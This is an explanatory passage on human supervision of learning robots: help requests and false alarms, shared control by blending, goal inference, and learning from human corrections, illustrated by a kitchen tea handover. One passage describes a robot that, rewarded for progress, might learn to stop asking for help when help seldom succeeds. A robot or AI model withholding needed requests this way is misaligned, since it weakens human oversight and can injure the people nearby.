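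The ratio of useful to needless requests gets worse as the robot improves. If only 20 of the 10,000 handovers are heading for an error, the same detector produces 18 useful requests, 499 needless ones and 2 silent errors. The person still gets more than three quarters as many requests as before, but only one in 29 is useful, down from about one in four.

Silent errors are also hard to find afterwards unless they cause a mess or an injury. The random queries in the mentor algorithms can reveal some of them, but slowly. If the person reviews a random 1% of the 9,330 handovers that raised no request, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 silent errors is about 18%.

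#### Why a threshold stops working

Builders usually set the threshold on recorded runs, and it may flag a different share of new ones. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set several detectors to flag 5% of a simulated arm's successful runs. On new successful runs, a simple detector, which measured how long the arm had been still, flagged about 7%, and a learned detector flagged 26.5%. In the kitchen, 26.5% would mean about 2,600 needless requests instead of 490.

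Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, note that a detector whose threshold was set in familiar conditions can also warn too late, or not at all, when the scene changes. They trained the detector and set its threshold on runs that included added clutter and reworded instructions, which improved detection in simulation and on a real arm. This helps only with changes that resemble the ones the builders included.

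Combining signals can reduce silent errors. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) observe that an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, and that some failures happen in scenes that look normal. Their system raises an alarm if the policy's internal activity is unlike anything from its training, or if its successive plans keep contradicting each other. These plans can be compared because the robot plans further ahead than it acts, so they overlap. On six physical tasks, each signal alone worked well on some, but only the combination worked well on nearly all.

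Either signal can also raise a false alarm, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes this risk for its own pair of detectors. If two detectors each flag 5% of good handovers and never flag the same one, the needless requests double to 980.

### Waiting for an answer

A correct request for help is useless if the answer comes too late. In one of their runs, Zhang and Cho trained SafeDAgger to predict one second ahead how far the learner would deviate from the expert. One second was enough for the program that served as the expert, but human drivers take longer on average to respond.

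People busy with something else may take longer. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked images of objects it had found. With the better of two alert systems, the robot was making progress again an average of 11 seconds after a request. A handover takes only ten seconds, so the kitchen robot would need to ask before it picked up the cup or have a safe way to wait.

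The chance to recover can also disappear before the alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of their simulator every few steps, then restarted failed runs from each saved point to see whether they could still succeed. Of 66 failures by one policy, only 14 had any saved point from which carrying on was likely enough to work. When the arm instead froze, let go of any object and pulled back before trying again, the number rose to 33. For every detector, in more than half of the cases where they could compare the timing, the alarm came after the last point from which carrying on could have worked.

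The same manoeuvre made recovery less likely with deliberately weakened versions of the policy. Letting go would also be a terrible response for a robot holding hot tea. What the robot should do while it waits therefore depends on what it is doing when it asks:

- If it has not picked up the cup, it can stay still.
- If it is carrying the cup away from people, it can put it down on a clear surface.
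- If the cup is near someone's hand, it can back away slowly and keep the cup level.
- If it is pouring, it can tilt the jug back before it stops moving.

Builders also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. The robot can put the cup down and abandon the handover, but it should never treat silence as permission to continue.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how often a failure detector can raise false alarms before it wastes more time than it saves. If every alarm makes the robot abandon its attempt and start again, the limit is 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, even for a detector that spots every failure immediately. They assumed that a reset takes ten times as long as a typical successful attempt, and they counted a failure only as lost time. Builders who want to prevent scalds can accept many more false alarms, as long as people keep responding to them.

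### When the robot asks too often

Frequent requests make people worse at their other work and can make the robots less productive too. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots and play a memory card game between requests. SafeDAgger led to an average of 22.1 interventions per session, compared with 7.9 for ThriftyDAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks instead of 3.0, and people found 33.0 pairs of cards instead of 17.7. People also reported less frustration, and the robots spent less time idle, since a robot that asks for help while the person is helping another has to wait.

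Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce needless requests by predicting whether help would be useful. Their system learned from 134 simulated runs to ask when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to get it moving. They compared it with a simple rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. Each person also did a session without alerts:

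| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in ten minutes | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload scores were lower even with the simple rule than with no alerts, because people didn't have to keep checking the robot. But people did not rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful than the simple ones, or trust the robot significantly more.

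Jiang and colleagues warn that too many requests can cause *alert fatigue*, where people start to ignore alerts or respond late. In the kitchen, where 490 of 670 requests are needless, a person might get used to dismissing them. If they dismissed one useful request in ten, another 18 errors would get through, nearly as many as the 20 silent ones.

Training a robot to ask only when help has worked before could create a different danger. Jiang and colleagues rewarded progress in exploring, and a wrong decision delayed the robot but injured no one. A kitchen robot with a similar reward might stop asking in situations where people rarely manage to help, such as when a cup has already begun to slip. Gao and colleagues caution that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. The builders would therefore need to penalise the robot for failing to ask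 according to the harm that could result, even when similar requests have done little good.

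## Sharing control between person and machine

When a robot signals for help, the person has to take over the whole movement, often within a second or two. In *shared autonomy*, the person and the machine both steer the whole time, so the person can make small corrections, such as easing a joystick to the left as the arm nears a cup. Engineers use shared autonomy in wheelchairs, assistive arms, cars that add to the driver's steering, and *teleoperation*, where a person steers a robot through a controller.

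The person steering is often also the one a mistake would hurt, as when someone drives the wheelchair they are sitting in. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* describes robotic arms that let people with quadriplegia pick up a cup and drink from it by themselves. If the arm tips a hot cup too early, a person who can't push it away can protect themselves only by using the controls.

### Averaging two commands

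The most common method is *blending*, which takes a weighted average:

command = (1 − a) × human input + a × machine input

The weight a is the machine's share of control, from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. If a is 0.5 and the person commands the arm to move forward at 10 centimetres per second while the machine commands 4, the arm moves at 7.

Blending can fail even when both commands are safe. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar, and its centre must pass at least 50 centimetres to either side to avoid hitting it. The rider steers to pass 60 centimetres to the left, and the software steers to pass 60 centimetres to the right. With equal weights, the chair drives straight into the pillar. If the machine's weight, a, is 0.2, the chair aims 36 centimetres to the left and still hits. It clears the pillar on the left only if a is below about 0.08,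 which leaves the machine with little influence over the steering.

Trautman (2015) proved in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that linear blending is in general not the best way to balance agreement with the person, safety and efficiency. Blending in effect assumes that the person and the machine each have one preferred path, with some variation around it. This assumption fails when they can pass an obstacle on either side.

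Some systems lower the blending weight *a* when the two commands diverge, which helps only if it falls far enough. Another remedy is to check the blended command before it reaches the motors. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, do this with a control barrier function, which filters the final command regardless of who contributed to it. Ten people in virtual reality steered a simulated arm around clutter to put three cubes in a basket. Blending without the filter tended to cause more collisions than no help. Adding the filter reduced collisions, but using the filter without blending led to the fewest. Guler and colleagues had only ten participants and do not claim that these differences were statistically significant.

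The filter also didn't estimate how fast obstacles were moving. In a separate simulation without human users, the obstacles moved at no more than 2.5 centimetres per second, far more slowly than a hand reaching for a cup. And a filter can't determine which way to go, so if the blended command is to drive straight ahead, the chair might stop in front of the pillar.

### Helping before the goal is clear

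Blending systems usually guess what the person wants before they help. If a table holds several cups, the software may not be confident of its guess until the arm has almost reached one. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, start helping earlier by choosing the movement that is best on average across the likely goals:

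expected cost = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × remaining cost of reaching it)

Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of the gripper, one 30 centimetres to the left and the other 30 to the right. Each is 50 centimetres away, and the software gives them equal probability. If cost is simply the distance left to travel, the options for the next 10 centimetres compare as follows:

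| Movement | Progress towards left cup | Progress towards right cup | Average at 50% each | Average at 80% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 7.6 cm | 7.6 cm | 7.6 cm | 7.6 cm |
| Towards the left cup | 10 cm | 1.8 cm | 5.9 cm | 8.4 cm |

At first, the arm's best move is straight ahead, which brings it closer to both cups. Then the person pushes the joystick to the left. If someone who wants the left cup is four times as likely to do this as someone who wants the right one, the probability that the person wants the left cup rises from 50% to 80%, and heading for it becomes better than going straight ahead. But if the gripper is already halfway between the cups, moving towards one takes it away from the other, so the software can't help until the person shows a preference.

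The software has to update these probabilities from the person's inputs alone. If it used the arm's movement, it would count its own help as evidence. For example, if it started with a slightly higher probability for the left cup, it would move the arm left, which would raise that probability and move the arm further left.

Javdani and colleagues tested the method with 23 able-bodied people, who used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. An ordinary blending system was confident enough to help only 31% of the time, and took 29 seconds on average to reach that confidence. The new method immediately pointed the fork downwards, which every bite required. With it, people succeeded more often and finished faster than with blending or unaided steering, but they felt less in control.

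The method also had a fault that matters for safety. When the software got a bite's position slightly wrong, it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. Over a plate, this might mean a missed bite, but a person being fed by the same arm could be fighting it with a fork near their face.

### Learning how to help

A learned system can take the person's command as input and output a corrected version, usually with the aim of changing the command as little as possible. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) sets a similar aim for a system designed with formal methods, in which the robot must meet a written safety specification while staying as close as it can to the person's commands.

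One approach is to train a *copilot* that adds a small correction to each of the user's commands. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes such a copilot, trained in a simulator with a simulated user. When people used it for fine assembly work in a study, it raised their success by up to 30%. In one task, it held the gripper steady above a peg and let the user decide when to grasp. It worked well with simulated users whose commands were late or noisy, although it had trained with a different kind of user.

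Another approach starts from a model of how the task normally goes. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. The model generates each movement by gradually refining random noise, and the software steers that process towards the person's joystick command. An alternative method mixes noise into the command and has the model clean it up. When the task was to put a grape in a drawer, steering reduced the arm's typical acceleration to about a quarter of that method's, which would matter a great deal if the arm were carrying a full cup.

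These systems need examples of what people intend, as well as examples of good movements. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, combine two estimates:

probability of an intention, given the command and the scene ∝ probability of the command, given the intention × probability of the intention, given the scene

If a user's joystick is noisy, the first factor is spread widely and the system relies more on the scene. To learn the second factor, the system trained on 900,000 simulated paths around obstacles, generated by a path-planning program because collecting that many from the participants was impossible. In tests with people, the system sometimes blocked a safe route around an obstacle because the planner's paths rarely went that way. Song and colleagues conclude that a system should train on data from the person who will use it.

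### Less effort, but no measure of harm

Most recent studies of shared autonomy measure whether it makes a task easier. In the main Assistron test, 17 able-bodied novices used a robot arm to open a drawer and put away a toy grape, an avocado, a pen and a tube of toothpaste. The arm made the large movements by itself and gave the person control just before gripping or releasing an object.

People using Assistron gave active input for 56.5% of the task time, 41.7% by joystick and 14.8% by voice. The task took 324.5 seconds on average, so they gave about 183 seconds of input. With a plain joystick the task took 305.9 seconds, and if that required input throughout, Assistron reduced input by about 40%. People found Assistron less tiring than the plain joystick but trusted it less, and they completed 91.3% of the subtasks with it instead of 96.3%. The vision-language-action model alone completed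 13.7%. The researchers didn't report collisions or any other measure of harm.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, dealt with a different problem, which is that nobody can list in advance everything a person might want to do in a kitchen. Their method uses a *particle filter*, which keeps a changing set of guesses, each with a probability:

1. A language model looks at a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as "open the oven".
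2. The software compares the joystick's direction with the movement each goal would require, and raises the probability of the goals that match.
3. When one goal passes 80%, the machine starts to help, with a set at only 0.1.
4. If the person steers against every proposed goal, the help stops. The language model later proposes new goals.

The person always controls the gripper, so the software can't open it too early and drop a cup. The study of this method, too, measured convenience. Twelve people tried the method on household tasks, and 11 preferred it to plain joystick control and two other forms of assistance. Success rates and completion times were similar to those with the plain joystick, but people spent less time steering. Participants complained that one of the other two systems "often resisted their inputs" and that the other kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

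*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to let people feel which goal the software has inferred. When confidence in that goal is low, the arm moves more sluggishly in directions that don't match it. When confidence is high, the system adds a pull towards the goal. Twelve people used the system to grasp stationery, and ten preferred it to both blending alone and no help. When people wavered between objects, their commands differed more from the robot's with ordinary blending than with no help, and differed less with the guidance field.

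Chen and colleagues also report an improvement in safety, which they measured by how well the arm avoided poses in which it can lose control of some movements. Avoiding these poses may prevent a sudden jerk, but this measure gives little indication of whether the arm would hit someone.

### Collisions and feeling safe

Two other studies counted collisions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoNav Chair*, had 21 people without disabilities ride a powered wheelchair down a corridor, around whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. Each person made two runs in each mode:

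| | Joystick only | Software only | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 42 runs | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time | 92.1 seconds | 72.8 seconds | 72.5 seconds |
| Joystick use | 61.2% | – | 14.0% |

Shared control was clearly safer than software alone. The evidence that it was safer than the joystick is much weaker, because the difference between 18 collisions with shared control and 27 with the joystick was not statistically significant. Everyone also used shared control last, after four recorded runs through the same corridor, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Five of the nine runs that ended early because of a collision were in shared mode. The study has stronger evidence that shared control reduced effort than that it reduced collisions.

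In the Robot Trajectron V2 study, 26 novices used a keyboard to steer a virtual robot around obstacles, with 20 runs per method in randomised order. One method combined Javdani and colleagues' approach with a simulated force that pushed the robot away from obstacles.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs not finished |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 5.4% | 0% |
| Javdani's method with a repelling force | 5.8% | 0% |
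| Robot Trajectron V2 | 0% | 2.7% |

At about 520 runs per method, these figures mean roughly 28 collisions without help and none with Robot Trajectron V2. That result shows only, with 95% confidence, that its collision rate in such scenes is below about one in 170 runs. In some of the 14 or so unfinished runs, the system overrode the person's commands or trapped the robot near the wrong goal. That is better than hitting a wall, but it would be dangerous if it kept a wheelchair user from leaving a road crossing.

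People's sense of safety did not match the collision rate. They felt much less safe with the repelling force than when steering unaided, although the collision rates were almost the same. The robot was hard to predict because it bounced about in narrow gaps and sometimes dragged people towards goals they didn't want. Robot Trajectron V2 eliminated collisions, but people did not rate it significantly safer than steering unaided.

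Builders therefore can't use a comfort survey in place of a collision count. How riders feel still affects safety, since a rider startled by the chair may jerk the joystick. In this study, the bouncing made people overcorrect.

None of these collisions involved someone's hand. In a separate experiment, Javdani and colleagues measured how close a robot came to people's hands. 28 people each tied ribbons around boxes while the robot stamped the boxes. The robot spent less time within 8 centimetres of the person's hand when it kept adapting to their likely next box than when it committed to an early guess. The person and the robot moved separately, so the result supports goal inference near people but isn't evidence for blending.

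### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose someone with limited arm movement is using the robot in the kitchen to drink tea. The cup is too hot, so they steer it away from their mouth. If the software has inferred with high confidence that they want to drink, it may treat this as a slip and move the cup back toward their mouth. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that robots that misread a user's goal can leave the person feeling disempowered and vulnerable.

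Sudden commands are especially hard to interpret. Many assistive devices take noisy signals, for instance from a chin joystick or a brain implant, and use software partly to smooth them. A sharp movement of a wheelchair's joystick could be a tremor, or the user could be reacting to a child who has run in front of the chair. A system that filters out every sharp movement will sometimes filter out an urgent correction. Builders can reduce this risk by adding a separate stop control that the software never blends or smooths, if the user is able to operate it.

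Most of the people in these studies had no disability, so the results may not carry over to people who would depend on the machines. *SAPS* (2026) cites an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred to keep control even when more help would have improved their performance. But in the Assistron study, the people who were slowest with the plain joystick saved the most time with assistance.

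People who gain the most from the help might also come to depend on it. A rider who uses the joystick only 14% of the time gets less practice steering unaided, which they would need to do if a sensor failed. The risk is plausible, but these studies did not test whether people steered worse on their own after months of assistance.

### Who caused the spill?

Shared control also makes it harder to learn from a mistake. Suppose tea spills if the cup moves faster than 15 centimetres per second, and the cup moves at the average of the speeds the person and the machine command. If the person commands 10 and the machine commands 30, the cup moves at 20 and the tea spills. The same happens if the person commands 30 and the machine 10. The machine should learn to slow down in the first case, but its command was already right in the second, and it can't tell the two cases apart from a recording of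 the cup's movement alone.

Builders can record the person's command, the machine's command, the weight used to combine them and the final command, then replay the person's and the machine's commands separately in a simulator or with cold water. The replays don't show what the person would have done without help, because people adapt to the machine. Javdani and colleagues found that some users let the robot do most of the work and gave only small corrections, while others often steered against it. Someone who pushes hard to counteract the machine may look reckless in the recording.

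Shared control can also make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. In the feeding experiment, five of the eight people who failed with the fully automatic system commented on the algorithm's failure. When people shared control, they did not blame the algorithm for its mistakes, such as misaligning the fork. If users of a home robot react similarly, its builders will receive fewer complaints about faults the software caused, and an injured user may take the blame for a movement they only partly chose.

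Fu and colleagues use a low value of a, so at least 90% of each movement command comes from the person, which makes the person's input clearer to learn from. Their system saves the path of each completed task and uses it to give better help the next time. In a scene where it began with no prepared skills, every participant succeeded by the third attempt. With more assistance, the person's input becomes sparser and harder to interpret. In shared mode, the wheelchair riders left the joystick alone 86% of the time. A learner that treated this as approval would also be learning from moments when the riders weren't paying attention.

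## Turning each correction into better behaviour

In the harm budget, a person caught 190 errors for every 0.1 expected injuries, or 1,900 errors per injury. At that rate, teaching the robot a skill would cause about 0.26 expected injuries if it takes 500 corrections, but only 0.05 if it takes 100. A robot that learns more from each correction is therefore safer to train.

Suppose the robot is swinging a full cup across the table too fast. A person takes the controls, slows the arm and steers the cup around the teapot. The recording shows what the robot did before the takeover, when the takeover happened, and what the person did next. It can also include the movement the robot was about to make. Learning methods differ in how much of this information they use.

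### What one takeover can teach

HG-DAgger keeps only the person's actions. If the person steers for three seconds at ten movements a second, the robot gets 30 examples of how to recover, and the policy learns to copy them by cloning. Kelly and colleagues began with 10,000 labelled moments of human driving and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds of takeovers. The resulting policy hit no simulated obstacles and never left the road when tested on a real car. A cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, but these counts are too small to show much. The researchers halted testing whenever pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area.

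They also used the timing of the takeovers to set a warning threshold. Each time the driver stepped in, they recorded how much several copies of the policy disagreed, which is also EnsembleDAgger's measure of uncertainty. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

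Copying a recovery doesn't teach the robot to avoid needing one. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning not to get so close. The paper's method gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last action before a takeover and 0 to every other action. Reinforcement learning then passes a reduced penalty back to earlier actions. If the penalty shrinks by a tenth per step, an action five steps earlier still gets about −0.59, so the car also learns not to speed up beforehand.

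With this method, the person only has to recognise a mistake, not perform the task well. In one simulated test, a robot hand had to turn a pen, and a program about 10% as good as the best available expert stood in for the person. The robot scored 64 out of 100 with RLIF and 29 with HG-DAgger. However, the program decided when to step in using a separate and better measure. When it stepped in at random, RLIF's score fell to 28. On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole on every attempt.

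RLIF also doesn't penalise harm that happens before anyone can take over. If the robot spills tea on someone in that time, its actions score 0, the same as for a perfect handover, so builders would have to add a separate penalty for harm.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, also learn from the movement the robot was about to make. Their software predicts where the robot will go if it keeps repeating its proposed action, and shows this path to the person. If the person takes over, the software records that their action was better than the robot's at the current position and at each of the next L predicted positions. For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

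−log σ(β × [log π(person's action) − log π(robot's action)])

Here π is the probability the policy gives to an action, β is a positive constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When β is 1, the quantity is 0.69 if the policy gives both actions the same probability, and falls to 0.11 if it gives the person's action nine times the probability of the other.

One takeover can thus teach the robot about dangerous positions it never reached. But the software has to estimate what the person would have done there. Slowing down gently may be the right correction at first, but half a second later, with the cup almost touching the teapot, the person might have to swerve. If L is too small, the comparisons miss the dangerous positions, and if L is too large, many of the comparisons are wrong. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learner can fall short, which includes both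 kinds of error. In simulator tests with programs and real people as teachers, their method needed fewer demonstrations than earlier methods.

### Learning from a push

Someone standing beside a robot arm may push it. Most controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the plan was wrong.

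Their robot plans by weighing up several features of a path, such as how upright it keeps a mug and how far it is from the table. Suppose the kitchen robot chooses the path with the lowest cost, where

cost = face weight × closeness to the face + tilt weight × tilt of the cup

When someone pushes the arm, the robot compares the path it had planned with the path after the push, and updates each weight:

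new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on planned path − feature on pushed path)

If the push reduces closeness to the face from 0.8 to 0.3 and the step size is 1, the face weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.7. The robot can then replan the rest of the movement, and it will stay further from faces in later handovers.

But people rarely change only one thing when they push an arm with many joints. Suppose the push also tips the cup, raising its tilt from 0.1 to 0.4. The same formula then lowers the tilt weight from 0.5 to 0.2, as if the person had wanted the cup tipped:

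| | Planned path | Pushed path |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the face | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cost before the push | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Cost after updating only the face weight | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cost after updating both weights | 0.58 | 0.29 |

Either update makes the path the person pushed the robot onto score better, but updating both weights cuts the weight on keeping cups level by more than half. The robot might then protect the next person's face but spill tea on their lap.

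To reduce this unintended learning, Losey and colleagues let the robot update only the feature that the person was most likely trying to correct. In the example, that would be closeness to the face, because it changed most. The robot can still update the wrong weight if the person pushes mainly to level the cup but moves it a long way from their face in the process. And if they push because the lid is loose, neither weight represents the problem. As one remedy, Bobu and colleagues had earlier proposed that the robot learn less from a correction when its current features explain the correction poorly.

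Losey and colleagues tested their approach in two studies where people physically corrected a real robot arm, so the participants were within its reach. In the first study, people taught the robot the task and preferred a robot that learned from their pushes.

### Trial and error with a person at the controls

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The robot starts with some demonstrations, then practises the task while an operator watches and corrects its movements when it gets into trouble. Half of each batch of training data comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice. The robot is rewarded only for finishing the task, which it might almost never do by chance, so the corrections also help it reach its first successes. Many later researchers have built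 on HIL-SERL, and it remains a common baseline, for instance in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which tested five tasks on a real arm.

In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) start from a policy that can already do the task some of the time, and leave it unchanged. A small network learns to add a limited adjustment to each movement, and the operator can supply the adjustment instead. They tested this on an industrial arm that had to place a plug, stand it upright or push it into a socket. The original policies succeeded 50% to 80% of the time, and after 40 to 90 minutes of practice the success rate was above 90%.

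The researchers also counted emergency stops, which most studies of this kind don't report. In an hour of training on the socket task, the arm triggered 15 stops when it trained without a person and 2 when it trained with one. It stopped when a joint reached its limit or when it met too much force. Too much force could also crush a trapped hand, so the reduction is encouraging, although it comes from a single hour of training with each method.

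*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores both the operator's action and the action it replaced. Training moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the replaced one. It does so strongly when the robot estimates that the operator's action is much better than what the policy would now do, and more weakly once the policy does about as well. In one task, the robot had to press a bell from above without knocking it over from the side, and the effect was strongest close to the bell, where a sideways approach was most dangerous.

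The trained robots then worked without help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

SILRI is another method that combines imitation of the operator with reinforcement learning. OHP-RL's advantage is clear for the ball, but not for the sandbag, where SILRI did almost as well. Both robots still failed in about a third of their attempts to move the sandbag.

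*ROVE* (2026) applies corrections to a humanoid robot with jointed hands. In each of three rounds, the robot practised and an operator took over when it was about to fail:

| Task | Initial demonstrations | Practice runs with corrections | Share of practice time under human control | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a whiteboard | 225 | 232 | 25.5% | 45% to 80% |
| Put bread in a toaster | 220 | 270 | 4.5% | 56.7% to 86.7% |

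The toaster figure is low partly because the robot often made three to five attempts to line up the bread before the operator stepped in. The operator would need to step in much sooner if the robot were lowering a hot cup into someone's hand.

The papers on ROVE, OHP-RL and HiL-ResRL don't mention anyone working within the robot's reach. The operators of the two arms used a 3D mouse (a knob that moves the gripper when pushed or twisted), and ROVE's operator used motion capture and a virtual-reality headset. These results show that corrections can teach real robots difficult skills within a few hundred runs or a couple of hours, but not how often a robot would hurt someone while learning a handover.

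### Clumsy and late corrections

Taking over a humanoid is much harder than nudging a robot arm with a mouse. In the ROVE experiments, a supervisor first paused the robot while the operator matched their pose to the robot's. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled their hands back or took some time to adjust. HG-DAgger trained its policies to imitate all of these movements, and the policies hesitated too. They did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

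*ROVE* therefore separates the operator's adjustment from the recovery that follows. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 500 for a failure. The software also applies the 500-point penalty at the end of the adjustment, so the robot learns to avoid the whole stretch that led up to it. A second network estimates the future score from each situation, and training favours movements that raise this estimate. In one comparison on the whiteboard task, the robot succeeded in 65% of trials with the penalty at the end of the adjustment and 50% with it at the start of the takeover. Each version had 20 trials, so the difference was only three successes.

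Corrections can also be too crude to copy, because someone who sees a robot arm coming at them may just shove it away. Mo and colleagues simulated this in the sandbag task by having the operator move the gripper out of danger instead of towards the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell only from 68% to 52%. This is useful evidence for robots that learn near people, who will protect themselves first.

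#### When people step in

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into coloured holes. Participants corrected the arm by grabbing and moving its gripper, so they were within the arm's reach. They believed the robot was learning and that successful trials would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed prepared paths, some of which led to the wrong hole.

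People often waited to correct the robot until it had almost finished. Of the 3,585 corrections, a follow-up study could use only 876 that came within the first 90% of the robot's path, which suggests that about three quarters came in the last tenth. Waiting was harmless when the robot was moving a block, but in a ten-second handover of a cup, the last tenth is the second in which the cup reaches the person's hand.

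The person's reaction time adds a further delay. At ten movements a second, a robot makes two or three more movements in the quarter of a second a person takes to react. RLIF puts its full penalty on the last of these, even though the mistake came earlier. The timing also depends on what people expect. In earlier work with the same participants, Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

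The timing of a correction, late or not, is evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a cup towards Ben, and Anna grabs the arm halfway. If 60% of people who wanted the cup to go elsewhere would step in by then, but only 10% of those happy for Ben to have it, the timing alone multiplies the odds that the destination is wrong by six. The robot can use this evidence before Anna has finished moving the cup.

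Wang and colleagues tested this idea by combining the timing with the position and direction of the person's first movement. For corrections in the first 90% of the path, the combination predicted the intended hole better than either kind of information alone. When they included corrections from the last 10%, adding the timing made the prediction worse. The timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper close to the right hole.

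#### Learning from before and after

In the follow-up study, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, software learns to score how acceptable a robot's behaviour is by comparing moments before and after a person takes over. It ranks each moment before the takeover slightly below the previous one, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting worse until the person found it bad enough to intervene. It ranks each point on the person's path after the takeover above the matching point on the path the robot had planned.

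Comparisons from after the takeover were particularly good for inferring the person's goal. Comparisons from before the takeover were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about one second. Combining the two worked well for both. Accuracy was similar for people whose corrections the software had never seen, so different people seem to object to some of the same things.

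A robot could use such a prediction to slow down before anyone has to grab it. But Wang and Fitzgerald tested the scores only on recordings, and haven't used them to change a robot's behaviour. The software predicts when people will object, which may not be when the danger begins. If it learns from people who wait until the last second, its warning may come too late.

### Training without a person

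People who supervise robots get tired, respond at inconsistent speeds and cost money for every hour of training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this limits how long and how widely robots can practise. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator's corrections with rules based on one recorded demonstration:

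1. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearby part of the demonstrated path, the software guides it back, unless that would mean going backwards.
2. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
3. Once the robot completes a run with fewer than ten such interventions, the software stops intervening.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this on six tasks, such as inserting plugs, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task. It learned at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six, although HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations. For the spoon, AutoSERL took 35 minutes and HIL-SERL took 70. A person still had to mark which attempts succeeded, but didn't have to watch for danger or take the controls.

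The rules do not protect bystanders. They track the gripper's position relative to the demonstrated path, which avoids only the obstacles present when someone recorded it. If a hand appears on the path, the rules do not respond. If the person pushes the gripper 3 centimetres away to protect that hand, the software may guide the gripper back.

Protection therefore has to come from other measures. In these tests, the gripper could move no more than 4 centimetres to either side of its starting position. Builders can also fence off the arm, stop it when someone enters the area and limit its speed and force. For a task like inserting a plug, keeping people away for 45 minutes is easy, and it is safer than having someone watch from within reach. A handover can't be learned this way because it needs a person within reach. AutoSERL also has only one path to fall back on, so its researchers don't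 expect it to cope with tasks that can fail in many ways.

### What near misses can teach

A takeover can turn an accident into a near miss that the robot can learn from, but it also prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened. If a person takes over 100 times because the cup is getting too close to someone's hand, the robot might have stopped in time in 95 cases and hit the hand in 5, but the recordings don't show which. The robot learns to avoid all 100 movements, including the safe ones, and its builders still don't know how dangerous it was.

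Developers can find out more by replaying the interrupted movements with cold water and a dummy hand. If five of the movements hit the dummy hand, training can penalise those five more heavily. But these replays leave out the errors that nobody caught, which may be more dangerous.

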